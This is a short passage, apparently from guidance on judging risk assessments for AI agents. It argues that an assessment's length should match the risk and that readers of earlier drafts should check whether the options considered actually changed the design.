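A short assessment can be adequate, because HSE expects the amount of work to match the risk. A page may be enough for an agent that sorts holiday photographs. Length is weak evidence of quality, since a company can fill a long document with test results that had no influence on the design. A reader who can get earlier drafts should check whether any option in them was new to the engineers, and whether the company changed anything after considering it.
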